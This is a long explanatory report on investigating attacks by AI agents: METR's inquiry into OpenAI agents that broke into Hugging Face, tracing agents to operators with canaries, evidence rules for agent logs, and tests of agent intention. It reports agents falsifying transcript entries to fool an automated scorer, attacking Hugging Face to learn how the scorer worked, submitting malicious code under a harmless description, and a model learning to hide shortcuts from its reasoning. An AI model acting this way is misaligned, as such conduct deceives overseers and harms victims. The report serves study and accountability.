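### False entries in the transcripts

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify them. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. These entries show a different command from the one the agent ran, or a result that the command did not produce. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. METR saw no sign that an agent had falsified a transcript to hide part of the attack on Hugging Face, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find, and METR's search missed some false entries that its researchers came across by other means.

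The agents were apparently trying to deceive an automated grader and rarely wrote about deceiving people. This makes little difference to an investigator, because the false entries went into transcripts that people later read.

A transcript alone therefore cannot prove that an agent did what it appears to have done. Investigators need to compare it with a record that the agent could not alter, such as the victim's server logs. Hugging Face could do this for much of the attack because it had its own logs and some of the agents' logs. If an action left no trace on anyone else's machine, investigators may have nothing to compare the transcript with.

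It was also hard to tell who had written each message, because anyone on the message board could post under any name. One agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. On 13 July some agents began adding cryptographic signatures, but only 429 messages had one by the end of that day. To identify authors, METR traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. In a random sample of 100 messages, it found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more.

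The agents do not seem to have falsified their written reasoning. METR searched for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. The reasoning may still be incomplete, but if the agents did not expect anyone to read it, they had less reason to make it misleading, and it is better evidence of their aims than a message written to persuade others.

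The transcripts also contained too much text for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive in submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The researchers could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

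### The terms of METR's investigation

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed on seven questions with METR. Six closely match questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves.

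OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it later estimated to contain roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. After the researchers called this a serious limitation in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With these, the collection covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. METR learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. If the investigation had ended with the first set, the researchers would have treated those records as more reliable than they were.

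OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many other passages. The researchers state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this because the transcripts are not public.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The period under review formally began on 26 June, but almost all of their data came from that one week. The agreement excluded the earlier message boards in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the adequacy of the company's safeguards and how the behaviour developed. Those subjects are central to judging what OpenAI could have foreseen, and for most of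 them the only detailed account is the company's own, which METR did not check.

The limits weaken the finding about motive less, since it depends on what the agents wrote during the week METR studied most closely. But Wijk and colleagues disclose a pressure that applies to the whole report. They knew a harsh experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outside researchers in after future incidents, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

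## Tracing an attack back to an operator

METR's researchers knew from the start whose agents they were studying, but most investigators begin with a victim's server logs and have to work back to an operator. *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, by the head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, lists the clues they combine, since one is rarely enough: infrastructure, malware, typing and command habits, working hours, traces of language, and the choice of victims. Investigators who use these clues assume that a person's habits or interests produced them, and agents undermine that assumption for some clues more than others.

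### Clues that an agent weakens

Rented servers and domain names remain fairly useful for tracing an operator, because somebody usually has to open an account and pay. But an agent can also obtain machines its operator never paid for, so the addresses in a victim's logs may not lead to the operator. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face partly from an outside machine they had used as a base.

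Coding habits are now a weaker clue to who ran an attack. Investigators used to link attacks through reused scripts and programming quirks, but a model writes in much the same style for all its users. In the Zhuhai session, the agent downloaded published attack code, so any quirks in it came from someone other than the hacker. The hacker's habits showed in the search script and custom instructions he had written for the agent, but those stayed on his server, where the victims could not see them.

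Language is harder to judge. Models tend to answer in the language of the prompt, so the Russian comments Google found in exploit_agent's code are still some evidence of a Russian-speaking operator, but an operator can ask for comments in any language. Conscia warns that an agent could imitate another group's naming, timing and techniques consistently throughout a campaign, which used to take a lot of manual work.

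An agent can also work all night, so the times of its scans reveal little about the operator's time zone. The times when a person typed orders would be more useful, but an investigator would have to get them from the operator's logs or the messaging service.

Tools are a poor clue if everyone uses the same ones, and Hermes Agent and Cairn have each already been used by more than one attacker. Conscia expects unrelated attackers with the same agent to leave very similar traces, while a single attacker may look different from one victim to the next because the agent chooses a new route each time. This is a practitioner's forecast, without measurements. Conscia suggests that analysts study how an agent makes decisions, such as how many failures it tolerates before it changes course. The Zhuhai agent, for example, quickly abandoned Langflow. However, such a pattern may identify only the model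 and framework, which many people can use.

### What the Zhuhai victims would have suggested

Conscia expects analysts to rely more on the choice of victims as other clues weaken, because someone still "selects the target". The espionage group that Anthropic caught did select its targets, but relying on victim choice would have been a mistake in the Zhuhai case.

Suppose an analyst had only the list of roughly 40 machines that the agent probed, all of them in China and running n8n. Criminals often avoid victims in their own country, where the police can reach them, and foreign spies have obvious reasons to target China. Either line of reasoning would have led the analyst away from Zhuhai. The analyst might also have wondered what the attacker wanted from organisations that automate their office work. But according to its log, the agent chose n8n because the published attack code had 258 stars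 on GitHub and the flaw had the maximum severity score.

A longer list of targets might not have helped. Unit 42 counts more than 460 across the manual and autonomous attacks, with confirmed victims in three countries. Seen together, they could have looked like the work of one erratic attacker or several unrelated ones. An analyst would have to know which attacks the hacker had directed himself before learning anything about his interests from them. Unit 42 instead supports its identification with his activity on GitHub, especially the service he maintained for news of software flaws.

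### New records and who holds them

Agents also leave evidence that a manual attack would not produce. The directory that the Zhuhai agent exposed contained session logs and tool settings, along with target lists, the hacker's command history and his API keys. API keys are credentials that connect a program to an account with a model provider.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | How investigators can lose it |
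|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and later orders | The operator, the messaging service and, for a hosted model, the provider | What the operator asked for, and when | The operator deletes them or discusses the plan elsewhere |
| Session logs | Whoever runs the agent's framework, usually the operator | The agent's steps, their results and any written reasoning | The operator deletes them or limits storage, or the agent adds false entries |
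| Configuration files | The operator | Which models and tools the agent had, its fixed limits, and whether it needed approval | The operator edits or wipes them |
| Account records | The model provider | The account, time, input and output of each request | The provider deletes them, or the operator uses someone else's account or a model on private hardware |

Provider records are especially valuable because the operator cannot delete them. The Zhuhai hacker used a setting that limited what Codex stored on his own machine, but Unit 42 notes that it does not affect the logs in OpenAI's safety systems. However, he sent his traffic to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools through a third-party proxy, so the account a provider saw may have belonged to the proxy. OpenAI says only that it believes the account it disabled is linked to the campaign.

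He connected to DeepSeek directly, so its servers received the requests from the 7 May session. Those requests may have included instructions that Unit 42 could not recover, but Unit 42's report mentions no records from DeepSeek. Police outside China would probably need help from the company or the Chinese authorities to get its records.

Providers can also delete logs before anyone asks for them. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI, partly for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversations. That is a civil copyright case, but a criminal investigator who asks too late could also find that the logs are gone.

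### Matching an attack to an account

Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had records of the agents, yet it took days for anyone to connect them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this general problem agent attribution, which means finding the operator who deployed an agent from something the agent has done. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the model account behind them, while the provider sees the account and every request to the model but not what the agent does in the outside world. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations can connect the two in individual cases, but they expect far too many cases to handle this way.

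An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, can trace an attack by planting a marker, called a canary, in something the agent will read. It notes when the agent reads the canary, then asks providers to search for it in their logs from a short period around that time. A provider that finds a match can warn or suspend the account holder, or disclose the account under legal process.

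The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference number. An operator can defeat it by having software reword everything before it reaches the model. Against such operators, the authority can instead use ordinary features of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Because each feature is common, the authority secretly draws a combination of *k* features from a list of *n*, and the provider reports a match if it detects at least *m* of those *k*.

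To avoid a match, the operator must remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the planted features without knowing which ones they are. In one messaging test, the list had 30 features, the authority planted five and a match required three. The operator had to remove three of the five, and could be sure of doing so only by removing 28 of the 30. The researchers choose features that the agent needs for its work, so removing them should make the agent less useful.

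Chocron and colleagues tried this in three settings. They generated 200,000 conversations between a person and an agent, marked web pages from a public archive, and ran a small hacking agent on 15 practice websites. Exact strings worked every time in the conversations and hacking sessions when the operator did not filter what the agent read. The table gives the results for combinations of five features. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any that appeared.

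| Setting | Detected, no evasion | Detected after general rewording | Detected after targeted rewriting | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting almost defeated the method in conversations with five planted features. Planting nine raised detection after rewriting to 84.7 percent, and the rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. In separate runs of the hacking test with six planted features, rewriting cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent. Operators could also discard anything that contained enough suspicious features, but in the hacking test this discarded 43 percent of unmarked sessions. These losses might be smaller with a stronger model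 than the one tested.

False matches are a more serious problem. At a rate of 3.6 percent, a search of 10,000 sessions would wrongly flag about 360. Stricter thresholds reduce the number, and the researchers intend the result as a ranked list for people to review. But the rate for hacking comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, all on the same practice sites. A provider's real traffic could produce a very different rate. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

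The method doesn't work against an operator who runs the model on private hardware, as BOSSAI's operator could have done with his altered models. It also depends on an honest provider that keeps logs. The authority has to place a canary where the agent will encounter it, which is difficult if nobody knows whom the agent will attack next. In the Zhuhai case, investigators could have set up decoy n8n servers in China, but the agent sampled so few of the installations there that, if it chose them at random, even a hundred decoys would have had only about a one in three chance of catching it.

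Providers may be able to search their logs after an attack. The researchers' definition of an exact-match canary includes any sufficiently long text that the agent read and that was unique at the time. In principle, a victim could give providers distinctive text that its server had sent to the agent, and they could search for it if they still had the logs and the operator had not reworded the text.

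### An identified operator with unclear aims

A match identifies an account. Investigators still have to show who was using it, because people steal, share and resell accounts. They then have to show what that person wanted. The procedure in *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the same kind of answer whether the operator was careless or malicious. The paper also considers an agent redirected by hidden instructions on a web page. The trace would lead to the operator's account, although an outsider had caused the attack.

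Investigators know the operator in both the Zhuhai and Hugging Face cases. Knowing the operator does not show whether the Zhuhai hacker cared whom his agent attacked, or that anyone at OpenAI wanted an attack.

Provider logs can help establish intent because they may contain the operator's instructions. But a model's input can also include standing instructions from the framework, results from tools and text from websites. An investigator therefore has to work out who wrote a sentence before treating it as evidence of anyone's purpose. The operator may also have lied. The group that Anthropic caught told Claude the work was defensive testing, so even an accurate log of its instructions would contain a false account of its purpose.

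Settings are similarly limited as evidence of intent. The Zhuhai hacker had configured four AI tools to act without asking permission, which shows that he was willing to leave them unsupervised. But programmers with no hostile purpose also do this to save time. He had also emptied directories of attack code after using them, which is better evidence that he knew he had something to hide, but doesn't show which victims he wanted.

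### Agent logs in court

In US federal courts, a party must authenticate a record under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. For a machine's output, the party can meet this requirement under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets the party use a written certificate instead of a witness to show this.

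The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) is in question. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, which examines federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026, discusses the concern that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. According to an earlier official memo, repealing the rule could cause trouble for simpler machine records.

The transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified were authentic in the sense that OpenAI's systems had really saved them, but they were not accurate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, says that a Rule 902(13) certificate does not establish reliability. It also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A court might therefore admit an agent's written reasoning even though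 the defendant cannot test it by cross-examination.

Prosecutors also need to show the chain of custody, meaning who has held the evidence and what they did with it. For the Zhuhai files, prosecutors would have to explain how Unit 42 copied them and show that nobody had changed the copies since. The defence could ask whether someone else had altered the originals while the server was exposed. A provider's logs or a victim's server records could help answer that.

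Missing files make it harder to trace an attack back to an operator. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a claim of AI fabrication, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of an original file and gaps in custody. A hacker who deletes files can leave several of these signs in genuine evidence.

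*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that Canadian judges should neither accept a claim of fabrication merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. One Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

### The status of proposed Rule 707

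Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which is not in force, concerns AI output that amounts to expert opinion but is offered in court without an expert. The 2025 version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have held this "machine-generated evidence" to the reliability standards that Rule 702 sets for human experts. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports an 8-1 vote in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

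On 7 May 2026, after mixed public comments, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its redraft covers only artificial intelligence. It would require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The redraft needs another round of public comment, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

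Even if courts adopted Rule 707, it would probably not apply to most entries in an agent's log. An entry showing that the agent sent a request at a certain time records an event, not an opinion. A classifier's finding that a session contained four of five planted features, or an AI analyst's label for an agent's motive, looks much more like expert opinion because it interprets the log. If an expert relies on such a result in testimony, Rule 702 already applies. Under the note to the redraft, judges would consider what records the system keeps or deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

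The committee is also working on a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which it may never propose. A party claiming that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The draft covers text, and it covers items fabricated only "in part", so read literally it could apply to a genuine transcript in which an agent had inserted a false command.

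## Can intention be measured? Tests on agents and experiments on people

A log can show which machine an agent attacked without showing whether the agent was after that machine in particular. To find out, computer scientists have proposed several tests that compare what an agent did with what it could have done, or with what it does when circumstances change. These tests examine only the software, but psychologists have studied how people divide blame between an agent and the person who instructed it.

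### The intention quotient

An agent that is trying to bring something about should act in ways that make it likely. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, turn this idea into a number. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probability that an action leads to each next situation. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in every situation. A program calculates the probability of the outcome under the agent's own policy (*P*), along with the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could give (*P*min and *P*max). The intention quotient is:

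(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

The quotient ranges from 0, when the agent made the outcome as unlikely as it could, to 1, when it made the outcome as likely as it could.

The quotient's denominator is the agent's "scope of agency", or how much the agent could affect the outcome. If the scope is very small, even a high quotient is weak evidence. The analyst chooses the thresholds for both measures. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues find evidence of intentional behaviour only if the scope is at least 0.5 and the quotient is at least 0.75. With the same minimum scope, a quotient of 0.25 or less is evidence of unintentional behaviour, and a quotient between 0.25 and 0.75 is inconclusive.

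Suppose an agent has time to attack either a clinic or a bakery. Each has a 10 percent chance of being breached by another intruder. If the agent attacks, the chance of a breach rises to 70 percent for the clinic and 90 percent for the bakery, which has weaker defences. The agent attacks the clinic nine times out of ten and the bakery otherwise.

| | Clinic | Bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of a breach under any policy | 10% | 10% |
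| Highest chance under any policy | 70% | 90% |
| Chance under the agent's policy | 64% | 18% |
| Scope of agency | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Intention quotient | 0.90 | 0.10 |

By the thresholds above, the agent was aiming at the clinic and not the bakery. It also passed over the easier victim, so ease of attack doesn't explain the choice. But the quotient doesn't show why the agent preferred the clinic, since it would be 0.90 whether the agent was looking for medical records or following an instruction to prefer clinics.

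The researchers tested their method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because no policy would have changed the chance of a collision much. They then varied the slipperiness, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached the threshold, so they concluded there was evidence of an intentional collision. A second driving policy had a quotient of 0.53, and the result was still undecided after 100 scenarios, while a third policy had a quotient of 0.14.

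*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes using this analysis to determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. For an intrusion, the answer would depend heavily on how the investigator describes the outcome. In the Zhuhai case, none of the n8n machines had the configuration that the agent's attack needed. If the outcome is a breach by that method, the lowest and highest chances are both zero, so the quotient is undefined, even though the agent was plainly trying to break in.

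The investigator could instead measure whether the agent selected a machine for its sample. If the agent drew the sample at random from the Chinese installations, the quotient for any particular machine would be about 0.004, which would count as evidence that the agent was not aiming at that machine. For the outcome "some n8n installation in China", the quotient would be close to 1. Both results are correct, and a lawyer could use whichever helped the client.

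The method also treats everyone except the agent under study as part of the environment. Once a few of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the next agent to join could hardly change whether the company suffered a breach, so its scope of agency for that outcome was close to zero, and the same would be true of hundreds of others. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave the question of how to assign responsibility within large groups to later work.

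### Whether the agent would have acted anyway

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) takes another approach, based on the agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 100 units of utility (a measure of how much he values a result) if Rufus dies, and none if Sibella dies. He would still plant the bomb if it could not affect Sibella, but not if it could not affect Rufus, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

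This simple test fails if Louis gains 50 units from each death. He would plant the bomb even if one of the two were certain to survive or to die anyway, so he seems to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if settled in advance, would remove his reason to act. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

An attacker who profits from every shop on a list is in a similar position. He would still attack if one breach were guaranteed, but not if all of them were, so he intends each breach even if he never read the list. For indiscriminate attacks, this result is more sensible than a quotient of 0.004.

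Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition. On their account, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative action would have been at least as good for it, had that alternative also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. With *U* for expected utility, *a* for the action taken and *b* for the alternative, the condition is:

*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*b*, with the outcome guaranteed)

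Again, the outcome must belong to a smallest set that meets the condition. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he got the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect it. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

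Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it would not intend the passengers' deaths under this definition. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers to demand a ransom would not intend the harm to patients, even if that harm was obvious.

The definition covers the steps an agent takes towards its goal. Under it, a robot that has to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off. On METR's account of the motive at Hugging Face, the agents broke in to learn about the scorer. They would not have needed to break in if they already had access to the company's systems, so on that account they also intended to gain access.

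Intention also depends on beliefs. In another example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but on the way he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, a death he did not intend. Likewise, an agent that finds a vulnerable server may intend to enter it without intending to enter a hospital's server, if nothing it has read identifies the owner.

### Changing the situation and watching the agent

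Investigators can't look up an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their test. The investigator guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answer as their original definition if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

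Ward and colleagues apply the idea to CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. With a coin placed right in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its aim. An agent trained with coins in varied positions changed its route. Ward and colleagues also told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying when the user had already said the word, but kept going when the user said "apple".

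The Hugging Face attack included something close to such an experiment. The agents could already generate correct flags but attacked anyway, so by the behavioural test, getting the answers was not a sufficient reason for the attack. An investigator could rerun the exercise, tell the agents how the scorer worked, and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

The results could still mislead, because an agent may act for several reasons, none of them enough alone. Ward and colleagues accept that nobody can check every combination of reasons in practice. The seven aims that METR's analysts found among the agents would give 127 combinations.

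A change to the prompt can also affect more than the investigator intended. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added a remark that named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user how to make it. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised them and given more weight to avoiding harm because of the remark. A rerun of the Hugging Face exercise could have the same problem, since an agent suddenly given a description of the scorer might behave better because it suspected a test.

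### Functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor in general. Evaluators give it tasks that involve planning, tools and interruptions. They score it from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipation of later consequences
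- volition, or action that the system starts without a prompt
- temporal commitment, or persistence over time and through disruption
- coherence, or consistency between means and ends

The average places a system at one of five levels, from 0 (below 1.0) to 4 (3.6 or higher). Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate this with an imaginary system that drafts and revises contracts, which scores about 3.0 and is therefore at level 3. They suggest that people supervise higher-level systems more closely or limit their memory, planning or access to tools.

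Equal weighting can hide a difference that matters for blame. A system that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, averages 3.2, as does one that scores 4, 2, 3, 4 and 3. Both are at level 3, though the first has shown no ability to anticipate harm. Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has yet validated the test and that systems might behave differently during evaluation.

The score also doesn't show why an agent attacked one organisation and not another. It could still be useful in a dispute about foreseeability, because a developer whose own tests had put a system at level 4 would have trouble claiming that nobody expected it to pursue its own plans.

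| Method | What it needs | Would investigators have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention quotient | A full model of the environment and the agent's policy | Rarely. The internet is too large to model fully, and a neural network does not store its policy in a readable form |
| Causal definitions | The agent's beliefs and utilities | Only as inferences from its logs and behaviour |
| Behavioural test | A working copy of the agent and a way to recreate the situation | Sometimes, if the settings survive and the model is still available |
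| Functional Intentionality Test | A working copy, suitable tasks and reliable raters | Often for the first of these, but the score does not explain a past attack |

### Written reasoning as evidence of purpose

Reading the agent's reasoning is much easier than running any of these tests, and sometimes the text is convincing. In a variation on the "banana" exercise, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it turned to "banana" once the user had done so. Its behaviour matched its written aim, which is a good reason to believe the text.

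If the text mentions no such aim, an investigator can conclude much less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts the model took to earn a higher score but failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

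These figures show how much an investigator can infer when an agent doesn't mention a shortcut. Suppose the investigator thinks the agent is as likely as not to have taken one, and assumes that an innocent agent would never mention one. Finding no mention would have reduced the probability of a shortcut from 50 to about 10 percent at the start of the training run, but only to about 27 percent by the end. The rates for another model or another kind of misbehaviour could be quite different, and an investigator usually won't know them.

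Cheng (2026) quotes Google's results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a page of forum comments, and adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be better than any current model at controlling what its reasoning contains. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. An investigator may likewise have to rely on an agent's reasoning before anyone has tested how well the model can control it.

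The reasons quoted from the Zhuhai log are fair evidence that the number of installations and the chance of success influenced the agent's choice. The lack of comment about the owners is weaker evidence that ownership did not matter, and it doesn't explain why the agent restricted its second search to China. An investigator could rerun the session without that restriction to see whether the agent adds it again.

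### How people divide the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. They ran five online studies of how ordinary people judge cases in which an AI causes harm. Participants in Britain and the United States read a short story in which someone's bank account is hacked. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the result. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

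The table gives the average blame ratings from four of the studies.

| Study and people recruited | What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (50 people) | User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 45 | 78 |
| 2 (159 people) | User orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| 2 | User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |
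| 3 (160 people) | AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| 3 | AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |
| 5 (160 people) | User orders the hacking, AI described as two parts | 93 | 48 for the language model, 50 for the tool that acts |
| 5 | User asks for money, AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 for the language model, 79 for the tool that acts |

Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method, but their blame fell no further when the AI also chose the goal. They assigned more blame to a person who decided to hack than to an AI that made the same decision. But they also assigned about twice as much blame to a user who had only asked for money as to an AI in the same role.

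In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer and recruited another 160 people. In one version, the developer learned from tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally responsible in both, although the law can treat ignoring a known danger very differently from failing to look for one. Adding the developer reduced the ratings for the user but hardly affected those for the AI.

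The fifth study suggests that a defence lawyer might reduce the blame jurors place on a user by describing the software as several separate parts. When the user had only asked for money, describing the AI as a language model and a separate tool cut the user's blame from 50 to 28, though the user had done the same thing. The figure of 50 comes from different participants in the second study, so some of the gap could be due to who took part.

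Participants gave about 87 points of blame to the user who ordered the agent to hack bank accounts, even though the order described only a class of victims and named none of them. This suggests that people care whether the operator chose the harmful method, and that they see leaving the choice of victim to the agent as little excuse. Carro and Lagnado did not test this directly, since they did not compare a version of the story that named the victim with one that didn't.

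Participants also learned from the stories that the user's goal was harmless. In a real case, that goal is the hardest thing to establish. An investigator who finds the instruction "make money" has to work out whether the operator was naive or hoped that the agent would steal. The ratings show how people judge a user whose aims they know, so they can't be used to work out what a real user intended.

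### From the agent's aim to the operator's

Even a perfect measurement of an agent's aim would not establish that the agent, its developer or its user had a guilty mind. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use "intention" to mean only the state of the world that an agent plans towards. Chiappetta and Mahari state that they are not measuring consciousness, and that current law does not treat AI systems as persons who can bear duties. They also warn that as systems act more independently, a developer may lack the mental state the law requires and a user may be too far removed from the decision.

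But an agent's aim can be evidence about its operator if the operator's choices produced that aim. Suppose investigators rerun the agent that preferred the clinic, using the operator's original instructions, and again get a quotient of 0.90. When they delete one line, the agent chooses the clinic and the bakery equally often, which lowers the clinic's quotient to 0.50. The deleted line therefore explains much of the preference. If the agent prefers the clinic whatever the instructions contain, the investigators should look for the cause in the model's training or the tools.

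OpenAI later made a comparison of this kind, using the instructions and software of its commercial products. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure dropped sharply, which is strong evidence that the test setup contributed to the Hugging Face attack, but not that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. An operator may write an instruction without realising what it will make an agent do. If records of earlier runs showed that the agent had already attacked a clinic, and that the operator had read the log and left the instruction in place, a prosecutor would have a much better case that the operator knew the risk.

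## Criminal law: whose state of mind counts

An operator tells an AI agent to "find vulnerable servers and get in". The agent scans the internet, finds a machine with an unpatched flaw and enters it. The machine belongs to a hospital the operator has never heard of.

A criminal court would look at the operator's state of mind separately for each part of the offence, because a person can intend a break-in without intending, or even imagining, the harm that follows. The outcome then depends largely on whether the victim's identity is part of the offence.

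### Levels of fault

Many US states have drawn on a template written by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. The text in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* has four levels of fault. For the result of an action, they are:

- purpose: the person's conscious object is to cause the result
- knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain
- recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result
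- negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it

The operator's purpose was to get into other people's servers without their permission. The plan depended on the agent finding a weak server, but under the Code a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm, as it would if the plan were to get in only if the owner agreed.

The operator's fault with respect to the hospital is lower, and it depends partly on scale. Suppose that 2 percent of vulnerable servers belong to hospitals and the agent picks at random. The chance that it enters at least one hospital's server is 2 percent for one break-in, 33 percent for 20 and 98 percent for 200. An operator who understood this and expected 200 break-ins would be close to knowing that some hospital would be among the victims, even though no particular hospital was likely to be. An operator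 who never thought about hospitals would be at most negligent with respect to them.

Many civil-law countries use another category, *dolus eventualis*, which German law treats as a form of intent. It applies when a person sees that a result is possible and accepts it, even if they would rather it did not happen. Someone who sees the same risk but seriously trusts that the result will not happen is only negligent. An operator's statement that "I don't care whose servers they are" is strong evidence of acceptance. An instruction to stay away from hospitals is evidence of trust, though a court might ask why the operator expected the agent to obey.

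Intent must also exist at the time of the act. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the murder convictions of two Berlin street racers because the trial court had found that they accepted a death only when it was too late to avoid the crash. By the same reasoning, an operator who first learns about the hospital the next morning did not, at launch, intend to attack it.

### The hospital in three legal texts

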